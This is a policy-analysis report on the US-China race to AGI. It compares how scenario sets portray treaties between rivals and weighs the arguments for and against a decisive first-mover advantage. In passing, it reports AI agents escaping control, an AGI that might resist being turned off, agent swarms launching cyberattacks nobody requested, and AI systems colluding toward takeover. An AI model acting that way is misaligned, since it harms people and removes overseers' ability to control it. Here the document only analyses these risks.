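The main difference between the two endings is whether safety research succeeds. In Licensed utopia, the rivals sign the full treaty only after researchers have solved most of the urgent technical problems. The story therefore offers some hope that rivals could share rules for a technology they can control, but less that they could hold back before they know how to control it, when restraint would matter most. It also shows only a brief success, because it ends little more than a year after licensing begins.

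CFG's Arms race future includes a second agreement between rivals. In July 2028, China proposes a pause in military AI and ties the proposal to its aims in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it could not verify the pause. In the Multipolar world ending, China then blockades Taiwan, and after a nuclear standoff the two powers agree to pause some of their military AI programmes. The European Union and several neutral countries help place independent auditors in data centres and chip factories. Satellites, tamper-evident cameras and hardware tracking support the auditors.

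As in The Corked Bottle, each side suspects the other of hiding facilities, and they repeatedly accuse each other of violations. But the truce survives because neither will escalate over intelligence it cannot verify, and after each crisis they reluctantly give the monitors more authority. The economic damage is serious, since governments also restrict commercial AI and markets fall. The scenarios by Pavel and colleagues and by CFG begin with similar doubts about verification but end in opposite ways. Together they suggest that a treaty with imperfect checks need not collapse, though neither is evidence about what would happen.

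In some of CFG's futures, the race weakens without a treaty. Officials in the Plateau future decide that AI will not provide a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race largely fades. In one ending of that future, the United States, the European Union and China remain rivals, but a wave of cyberattacks gives them a common problem, and they pass matching laws against publishing very large models.

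### Restraint in footnotes and among allies

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend much more restraint than their scenarios portray. They want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, but none of the five scenarios shows governments doing this.

In a scenario called Precarious Precipice, AI in 2030 is very capable but still short of AGI. Technical obstacles have held it back, at least for the moment, and one discovery could set off a rush to superintelligence. According to two footnotes, a coordinated global ban could produce a similar plateau. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the ban would be "challenging to maintain", but that if it held, the world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than with a plateau caused by technical obstacles.

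One of their design choices helps to explain why this future has no scenario of its own. They treated a plateau in AI progress as nearly interchangeable with continued fast progress, because a plateau might end without warning. They made a parenthetical exception for a plateau "imposed and assured by policy", but did not give it a separate scenario.

Joint control gets similarly little space, with a single superintelligence controlled by several governments appearing as one line in a list of variants. Yet in another footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that shared control by rival military powers may be the only safeguard strong enough to stop one faction from seizing such a system, since each power could threaten to retaliate. This is a serious argument for cooperation between rivals, and a story could have tested it.

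The workshop participants in Ottawa had mixed views on mutual restraint. One said that "Mutual disarmament will not happen." Another group considered a state that pretends to destroy its superintelligence under an agreement but keeps using it in secret. Others suggested that weaker AI agents could monitor an agreement between countries that did not trust each other. In the scenario about an uncontrollable superintelligence, some companies hold back, either by building AI that is safe by design or by keeping it contained, but they lose to more reckless competitors. Restraint by only some developers also fails in RAND's AGI Coup.

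*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), replaces the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025. The new set rates five futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including global cooperation. A rating of 1 means that rivalry over the most powerful AI leads to fragmentation and conflict. A rating of 5 means that countries agree on shared standards for governing AI, but strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

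Even the top of this scale is therefore well short of rivals agreeing to stop or limit AI development. GO-Science explains that the ends of its scales mark what is plausible by 2030 and are not absolute limits, so a treaty negotiated in the 2030s would not contradict the scale.

The Slow Burn future, in which AI progress slows, also involves little cooperation, yet it scores 3 out of 5. Its section on cooperation describes strategic competition, growing use of trade controls and frequent cyberattacks by states. Tensions don't escalate much because AI has made defences strong, so the peace does not depend on an agreement.

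Cooperation is stronger in the Augmented Growth future, which GO-Science added to the new set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Allies adopt common safety standards that generally keep AI technically safe and prevent its worst misuse, though confirming that countries comply "remains challenging". The summary mentions only allies and does not describe mutual restraint between rivals. In the Take-Off future, by contrast, China is close behind the United States, and the resulting arms race takes priority over safety.

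The table compares the futures in which restraint has the largest part.

| Set and future | Do rivals agree and keep to it? | Trigger | Checks | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues: The Corked Bottle | They agree, but both cheat | A large AI accident | Monitoring of data centres, with gaps | Open, with both considering whether to break the treaty |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: none of the five | No; a global ban appears only in footnotes | For the ban, a judgement that AGI is too dangerous | Not described for the ban | No story |
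| CFG: Licensed utopia | Yes, for about a year before the story ends | An AI agent's escape, then a safety breakthrough | Licences, audits and on-site inspections | Members raise the capability threshold together |
| CFG: Unstable pause | For about two years, then both loosen it | The same escape, then a company's warning | Public releases are visible, but internal work is not | Both openly start limited pilot programmes |
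| CFG: Multipolar world | Uneasily, with repeated accusations | A nuclear standoff over Taiwan | Independent auditors, satellites, cameras and hardware tracking | The truce holds, and three blocs form |
| GO-Science: Augmented Growth | The summary describes agreement among allies | None in the summary | Compliance is hard to confirm | Mostly secure AI and an economic boom |

The comparison covers only four scenario sets, all from North America and Europe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota alone list seven other AI scenario studies, of which only CFG's is included here. The table shows what some prominent authors chose to portray, but not how the whole field treats cooperation. The number of futures with a working treaty also doesn't indicate how likely such a treaty is.

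In these scenarios, every agreement between rivals follows an accident, an attack or a nuclear crisis. Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to develop mechanisms for cooperation before such an event. They argue that political limits can shift suddenly, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Does the race crowd out other futures?

One could object that these sets focus so much on the race that they leave little room for futures in which rivals cooperate or limit AI for safety. This objection is strongest against RAND's set. Its grid has a column for halted development, but none for AGI developed under rules both rivals accept. A future like Licensed utopia would fit badly because it neither stops development nor clearly strengthens one side against the other. An agreement between rivals would fit most easily as a halt, but both powers undermine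 the only agreed halt in the set. The set therefore includes several ways to win or lose the race, but no lasting agreement to end it.

One defence of the set is that it records expert judgement. Pavel and colleagues write that their scenarios represent the subset that interviewees paid most attention to and considered most impactful. Many of the interviewees' doubts about global governance appear in The Corked Bottle, especially the distrust between the two powers. This defence works well for that scenario but less well for the whole set, because the experts were divided. If the sceptics' views justify a story about a failing treaty, then the views of those who wanted a CERN for AI justify one about a shared project that works.

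Another reply is that the set was meant to explore extreme outcomes, not to cover every possibility. Pavel and colleagues say so plainly, and they describe the halted futures as incomplete examples. But if unlikely futures belong in the set, the experts' doubts are not a reason to leave cooperation out. A treaty on AGI that the United States and China kept might be improbable, but it would transform world politics. The set already includes an AGI takeover that requires more collusion between AI systems than any research has shown.

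The strongest argument for including many bad futures is that a government must prepare for disasters even when they are unlikely, whereas it can usually cope with good news when it arrives. Pavel and colleagues justify their attention to improbable events partly by the need to avoid catastrophe, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme scenarios partly because people tend to neglect them. This argument is sound, but it does not fully explain RAND's choices, since two of its eight futures turn out well for the United States. A working treaty would also take a lot of preparation, including trained inspectors, monitoring equipment and agreed thresholds. A planner who reads only about a failing treaty learns how one might fail, but gets less help in working out what would make one last.

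GO-Science has a further defence that applies only to its own set. Its scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government because British officials use them to test policies, and GO-Science notes that the right intervention could produce better futures. This design excludes a treaty that British diplomats helped to negotiate, but not one that the United States and China reached by themselves.

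The criticism that these scenarios leave out cooperation is fair to RAND's set and partly fair to the Canadian one, which recommends preventing AGI until the risk is judged tolerable but includes no scenario in which governments do so. CFG's set shows that scenarios can cover both racing and cooperation, since it devotes one future to an arms race but also includes rivals reaching agreement. Hopeful scenarios can mislead too. Licensed utopia depends on researchers making a major safety breakthrough at a convenient moment, and a government that modeled its plans on the treaty without noticing this would be badly prepared if the breakthrough never came.

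## The case that the race is real and the first state to AGI could win it

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions similar warnings from President Donald Trump. That same month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown for safety. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China.

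Some Democrats talk about China in the same way. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a House committee a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, and then warned that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). That claim is disputed, but even if it is true, someone still has to explain how reaching AGI first would give a state power over its rivals, and why the rival would be dangerous if it won.

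### Wonder weapons

The best-known military argument comes from two RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who published a paper on AGI and national security in February 2025. Mitre presented its main points to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre does not predict that this will happen, but considers AGI plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, that the government should plan for it. AGI would create five problems:

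1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive military capability.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a country strong. For example, it could make forces easier to find, or make large numbers of weapons more useful than precise ones.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs, step by step, how to develop dangerous weapons.
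4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act independently, escape human control and resist being turned off.
5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself lead to war, because rivals could misjudge each other's progress or intentions.

The case for racing rests mainly on the first problem. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase is adapted from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike would destroy an enemy's weapons before the enemy could fire them. States have reason to hesitate before launching a major cyberattack if the victim can hit back. Mitre imagines an AGI so good at finding and exploiting holes in the enemy's defences that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

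Mitre doesn't describe what would happen next, but two invented states, Arden and Brise, can illustrate how such a strike might turn a short lead into dominance. Arden, which has an eight-month lead, sets a million AI programmers to work on Brise's military networks, and within weeks they find ways into the systems that Brise would use to strike back. Brise's engineers can't repair the holes because they don't know about them and have no comparable AI to search for them. Arden can now threaten Brise's banks and power stations with little fear of a cyberattack in return. It can also extend its lead to three years by wrecking the data centres where Brise is training its own AGI, and use that time to work on its next weapon.

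The attack on the data centres is the crucial step, because Arden uses it to stop Brise from catching up while Arden has a temporary advantage. If Brise believed Arden would attack, Arden might only need to demand that Brise close its AGI programme.

The advantage therefore does not have to last long by itself. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, calls the first-mover advantage in this area "significant but perishable", whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The first state with such a tool could repair its own software before a rival could search it for holes. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, interviewed in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that even that long with superior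 cyber capabilities "really matters". A perishable advantage also gives its holder a reason to use it quickly. The rival has to take this into account even if, as a sceptic could say, the advantage is not worth a race.

This argument also works without a recognisable threshold for AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable", but Arden would notice that it could get into all of Brise's networks even if its scientists were still arguing about whether their system was an AGI.

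The strike in this example prevents Brise from retaliating by cyberattack, but if Brise has nuclear missiles on submarines, it could still respond to the destruction of its data centres with a nuclear attack. For full dominance, Arden would need to neutralise those weapons too, or convince Brise that it had.

Mitre and Predd also supply some of the best reasons to doubt the value of coming first. On the second problem, Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on military innovation, which suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough. The fifth problem is a direct warning about racing. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, adds that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a crash programme to build a wonder weapon would probably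 increase instability and leave less time to check that the AGI was under control.

Even so, in a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre urges the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to prepare plans in case "the Chinese get ahead". A government can investigate whether such a weapon is possible without committing itself to build one, and if one is possible, it would want to know before its rival did.

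### A lead that compounds

The second argument, which does not depend on any particular weapon, is that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for *The Washington Post*, compares AI with missiles in the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But better AI, unlike a better missile, helps to build its successor, so the leader improves faster than the follower. Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology company Anduril, thinks it could therefore become "impossible for you to ever catch up".

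As a hypothetical example, suppose two countries' AI systems improve along the same path, with one nine months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, nine months is three doublings, and the leader's systems are 8 times as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 512 times as capable.

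In all three cases, the follower reaches the leader's present level in nine months, but the advantage this delay gives the leader becomes enormous. Brose is therefore right that the follower would never catch up as long as the leader kept going and both stayed on the same path. The leader could also do far more with its nine months, such as preparing a cyber strike that the follower's systems could not detect. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead that would matter little in most technologies might be enough to win.

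There is now evidence for the premise that AI accelerates AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He says this is happening across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The argument also depends on the leader keeping what it has learned to itself. Chhabra says that the American lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers were not distilling American models, that is, training their own systems on those models' outputs. A follower that can copy does not have to repeat every step the leader took. The argument would also weaken if progress slowed at some level of capability, because the follower would then reach that level too. How long a real lead would last depends on the strength of these effects,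 which the simple arithmetic cannot determine.

Brose and Amodei draw different conclusions from the same acceleration. Brose wants the United States to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but thinks it cannot afford to slow down. Amodei fears that self-improving AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and wants companies to slow down. Both concerns can be correct, because if capability doubles every month, a developer that pauses for three months gives up an eightfold increase in capability, while one that continues may produce three generations of AI that nobody has had time to test.

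Brose's company makes autonomous and AI-driven systems for the military, so it could benefit if governments accept this argument. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei accepts much the same premise but argues for a slowdown.

### The rival's character

The arguments so far would apply equally to a race between two democracies. But if France and Britain were competing to build AGI, few people would call it a catastrophe for either to come second. The case for racing China also depends on what China's government would do with the technology, and on whether the United States could reach an agreement with China instead of racing.

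Bill Drexel is pessimistic about such agreements in *Promethean Rivalry*, a report that CNAS published in April 2025. Drexel expects little cooperation between the two countries on AI and wants the United States to hold clear superiority. If cooperation is unlikely, the choice is between an American lead, a Chinese lead and a close contest. A clear American lead looks attractive even to someone who would have preferred a treaty.

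Amodei has made a similar case for years. In an opinion article co-written for *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. It would work like "a country of geniuses contained in a data center" and could design new weapons or cure diseases. He urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. In an interview with ChinaTalk that year, he also argued that a clear lead would be safer than a close race, because a company or country with rivals close behind has little time for testing, while one that is well ahead can accept some delay.

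By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about the speed of AI development, but not about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, and he proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

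*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), however, quotes Amodei's condition that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warns that if the companies slow down by more than that, projects associated with the party will pull ahead.

Amodei expects one of two bad outcomes if China takes the lead. The Chinese projects might take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and lose control of their AI. Or they might keep control, in which case they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. This is a strong form of argument because it doesn't depend on whether China could control what it built.

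The argument assumes that American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones. Shultz objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies are plainly not preventing such failures now. Amodei's essay partly supports the second point. He gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. If both countries are careless, an American lead removes the danger of Chinese military domination but does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

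Bauschard (2026) accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what a lead in AI consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a better model also still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained military units to build and use drones. This is a good objection to treating every Chinese benchmark success as an emergency. But China is already a great manufacturing power, so better AI could be what it lacks, and a Chinese lead in models might be more dangerous than an American one of the same size.

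Bauschard also says Amodei assumes that AI will stay obedient whenever he discusses China. This criticism is only partly fair, because the first of Amodei's two outcomes is that China fails to control its AI.

A more serious difficulty is that a useful slowdown might be longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. But Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months, as does Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If American companies slowed down by a year and China did not, they would finish three to six months behind.

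The measures Amodei recommends against China would help close this gap. They include denying it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on unauthorised distillation and improving security at AI companies. Chhabra estimates that ending distillation alone could extend the lead to about 18 months, which would be enough for the slowdown Amodei wants. Shultz regards distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a security threat, though it can be both. Anthropic would certainly gain from weaker competitors, but if the lead determines how long the United States can safely slow down, anything that shortens it is also a safety problem.

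In a second essay in November 2026, Amodei repeated the central claim that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than any lead the United States has, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. But Lifland still accepts part of the case for staying ahead. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

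Anthropic also presents this view in a 2026 policy paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. The paper describes the main task for democracies as avoiding "squandering our advantage" and argues that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms for its use. Readers outside the United States may accept that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and still be uncomfortable with overwhelming American power. For them, the argument shows only that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

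### Planning for the worst case

A planner who doubts every argument above could still have reason to include a racing rival in a scenario. Preparing for a hostile rival that never appears would waste money, but failing to prepare for one that does could lose the country its independence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reason similarly about a five percent chance of AGI.

To see how the defence works, suppose that a capable, hostile rival has a probability *p* of reaching a decisive AGI first if the planner's country does nothing, and that this would cause a loss of 1,000 in some invented unit. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 1,000*p*. Suppose also that racing adds a loss of 20 whether or not the danger is real, but reduces the expected loss from the rival to 400*p*, for a total of 20 + 400*p*. If *p* is 5 percent, the expected loss is 50 from doing nothing and 40 from racing, so the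 planner should race even though there is a 95 percent chance that the effort will prove unnecessary. Racing is better whenever *p* is above about 3.3 percent.

But racing could cause losses beyond the money spent on it. A hurried programme could lose control of its AGI or frighten the rival into attacking, the kind of disaster Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid. If racing adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster whose loss is also 1,000, its expected loss rises by 20, to 40 + 400*p*. When *p* is 5 percent, racing has an expected loss of 60, which is worse than doing nothing.

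Racing and doing nothing are not the only options, however. A government could improve the security of its AI companies, defend its networks and make plans for a Chinese breakthrough without speeding up its own AGI programme. Suppose that these hedges cost 10, reduce the expected loss from the rival to 600*p*, and add no new danger. The best choice then depends on the probability:

| Expected loss | *p* = 1 percent | *p* = 5 percent | *p* = 20 percent |
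|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Hedge | 16 | 40 | 130 |
| Race | 44 | 60 | 120 |

With these numbers, a government should do nothing if *p* is below 2.5 percent, hedge if it is between 2.5 and 15 percent, and race if it is higher. Other numbers would move the boundaries. For example, someone who thinks racing adds a 5 percent chance of disaster would not race even at a *p* of 20 percent. Someone who expects compounding to make second place hopeless might think hedges achieve little, and would race at a lower *p*. The example treats *p* as fixed, although a race could lead the rival to try harder.

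A country may also lose less by not racing than the example suggests. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down without giving up its advantage, because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. If that is right, a country can prepare for a hostile rival and still take more time over safety.

The difference in consequences therefore gives planners a good reason to include a racing rival in their scenarios even if they think one is unlikely. But planners who reason this way should also prepare for other unlikely disasters, including an accident caused by their own haste. This reasoning also doesn't justify a set of scenarios like RAND's, in which the rival is always racing, because a planner deciding between hedging and racing has to compare a scenario in which the rival is racing with one in which it isn't.

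## The case that reaching AGI first would not decide the contest

A state that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and CNAS doubts that it always could. The AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. A navy might have an AGI that is very good at finding submarines, but too few sensors in the ocean to supply the data it needs. A factory owner might have an AGI that could run every machine, but keep the workers because robots cost more.

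### Five ways to turn AGI into power

CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. It expects all five to be complicated and limited. Other writers' work helps show where each could stall.

AGI would raise economic output only where firms put it to use. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* points out that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy.

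A state could also use AGI to shape what people read and believe, at home and abroad. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any message could make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. If people suspected that a message was AGI propaganda, they might resist even harder. James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to the Perry World House collection, expects such campaigns to produce more distrust and division, not mass agreement. Division would weaken a rival and so give the leading state some power, but much less than it would have if it controlled what the rival's people think.

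Losing control of an AGI would weaken the state that built it, but how much power that state lost relative to its rival would depend on where the damage fell. An accident that wrecked only the leader's banks would help the rival, while one that spread across the internet might leave both countries poorer and the balance of power between them about the same.

AGI could also weaken the first country to build it by disrupting that country's politics. CNAS worries that social cohesion could deteriorate, and recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. A government facing mass unemployment after building AGI might have little attention for foreign policy, although one that handled the transition well could end up stronger.

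Those who expect a decisive lead can reply that AGI would help with the conversion. A government could ask its AGI which uses would be worthwhile, and have it design the missing sensors or cheaper robots. Fearon doubts that good ideas would remove most of the delay. Even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight superbly, people would still have to build the factories, which involves a thousand small decisions on which they have conflicting preferences and private information. Turning the drones into something an army can use would take thousands more. An AGI could advise on all of these decisions, but it could not remove the conflicts between people's preferences.

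### Genius and speed on the battlefield

The case for racing relies most on the military mechanism. Weisiger accepts that AGI would give its owner real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. An AGI could make smarter and faster decisions than human commanders. Weisiger examines intelligence and speed separately because they face different obstacles.

An AGI's intelligence is of limited use against an opponent who acts unpredictably. Suppose Brise can attack Arden through a northern or a southern pass, and Arden, which has AGI, has enough troops to hold only one. If Brise's general chooses by tossing a coin in private, Arden's AGI will guess correctly half the time, however intelligent it is. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. But as Fearon acknowledges, an AGI might anticipate the attack once the general has sent the order.

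Even the most admired military plans were gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the best available gamble but could not eliminate the risk.

Good defences could also limit the advantage of reaching AGI first. Modern armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, so an attacker who masses troops in one place risks losing them. An AGI might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be very heavy. It might also have blind spots, as current AI does, and a determined enemy would look for them.

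Weisiger thinks cyberwar is where AGI is most likely to outperform people. But Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. Armed forces also protect their most important systems with air gaps, keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks, and Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. The Stuxnet attack did reach computers in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, but getting into one plant is much easier than simultaneously getting into every system an enemy could use to retaliate.

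Even if AGI's speed matters more than its intelligence, an opponent could adapt to it. Drone swarms controlled by an AGI could overwhelm local defences, and constant surveillance could leave an army with nowhere to hide. But in Ukraine, each new use of drones has led the other side to respond, sometimes with advanced jamming equipment and sometimes with nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target, so an AGI-enabled army would lose equipment constantly and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced it. Weisiger adds that many of the benefits of speed will come before AGI. A rival with good ordinary AI would have some of them too.

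These limits protect strong armies much better than weak ones. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between the most advanced militaries and those unprepared for modern war. The first state to have it might therefore gain a large advantage over a small neighbour but a much smaller one over another great power.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If so, Weisiger's examples may be poor guides, because they mostly come from wars between sides with weapons of roughly the same generation. Even with good luck, an army from 1920 would lose badly to one from 2020. But the leader would have to manufacture its new weapons as well as design them, so the dispute is largely about how fast an AGI could build and supply factories.

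Militaries can automate sensors, weapons and much of their prediction, but Jon Lindsay argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that they can't automate the judgement that directs these, which depends on values, goals and what people are willing to die for. Even if he is right, the leading state's own commanders could supply that judgement and leave the rest to AI.

Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, an estimate that progress in 2026 has made hard to defend. A point that holds up better is that AI companies, defence contractors and the officials who buy from them all have reasons to exaggerate what AGI would do in a rival's hands.

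### What nuclear weapons would still do

Fearon's chapter contains the most detailed argument that reaching AGI first would not give a state a decisive military lead. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally it would be almost helpless against a determined major power. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

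Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

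An attacker striking first would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. If there were 100 of these targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all would be only about 37 percent, and a single survivor could destroy a city. An AGI could improve the chance of destroying each target, but the defender could add decoys. Fearon also doubts that an AGI could calculate the odds reliably, because nobody could test such an attack in advance. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

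A perfect defence looks even harder, because missiles are not the only way to deliver a nuclear bomb. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small devices into its enemy's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already been developing one such alternative, a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

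One can always reply by imagining a more powerful AGI. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Fearon admits to having no good countermeasure to an AGI that could brainwash the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. But racing would not make much sense in that case either, because people could not safely trust even their own government with such a power.

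Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicts new weapons of mass destruction and "impenetrable missile defense" that would upset deterrence rapidly and repeatedly, an argument that doesn't require mind control. This is a serious reply to Fearon because his countermeasures take time. If a state had to redesign its nuclear forces every year, its enemy might attack after the old design had failed and before the new one was ready. But the enemy would have to be sure that this moment had come, and would face its own delays in building missile defenses for a whole country.

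Fearon concedes that a narrower advantage is possible. If one side could use AGI to remove every flaw from its own networks while disabling the other side's communications and surveillance, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. The advantage might let that side win a fight over disputed territory, even if it could not send tanks into a nuclear power's capital.

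Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks those who favour racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the United States stood by while China caught up, it would have gained only a head start. If it wrecked China's data centres, as Arden wrecked Brise's, it would risk nuclear retaliation.

The result of Fearon's auction would depend on how much each side cared. A government that expected to lose its independence permanently would care a great deal. But few governments would start a nuclear war over a data-centre fire that might have been an accident. Slow, deniable sabotage could therefore extend a lead when an open attack could not.

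### Adoption without a finish line

The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage. On this view, the race would not leave one state with AGI and its rival without it, as this report has assumed so far. The leader would only have somewhat better AI at a given time, and a country that makes good use of slightly older systems could gain more than the leader. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* adds that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

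Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of AI competition. He expects countries to compete over the long term to spread AI through their economies. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he describes how national security circles instead imagine a race to AGI that one country will win within a few years.

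The argument draws on Ding's earlier book about the industrial revolutions, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that the country that rises furthest is the one that most widely adopts general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry. Many historians instead attribute the rise of new powers to invention in leading industries such as textiles or chemicals. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools through American industry and to the country's many trained mechanical engineers.

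Adoption is slow because people have to reorganise their work around a new technology. Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing a large steam engine with a large electric motor, which changed little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Someone had to think of this, pay for it and retrain the workers, and most owners waited until their old equipment wore out.

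China could do well in the contest even if American companies always had the best model. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The United States can take more than a year to certify an AI model for military use. If the American lead over China is six to nine months, as Tarun Chhabra estimates, China could have an equally good model before American forces are allowed to use theirs.

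People who fear a sudden shift in power can also accept much of this argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could "rupture the balance of power", but they also expect a country's strength to depend on how well it adopts AI.

### Five races, and how a runner-up could win

If adoption matters this much, a single race to AGI is a poor description of the competition. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five races between the United States and China:

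1. To innovate, which includes the race to AGI.
2. To bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies.
3. To spread AI through the economy while managing the disruption.
4. To supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries use.
5. The race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre, who also co-wrote the RAND paper on wonder weapons, think the United States has a narrow lead in the first race and a much weaker position in the other four. They write that being first "may not prove decisive" as the best models become easier to obtain. They still want Washington to protect its lead with export controls and better security, because a lead can be valuable even if it doesn't settle everything.

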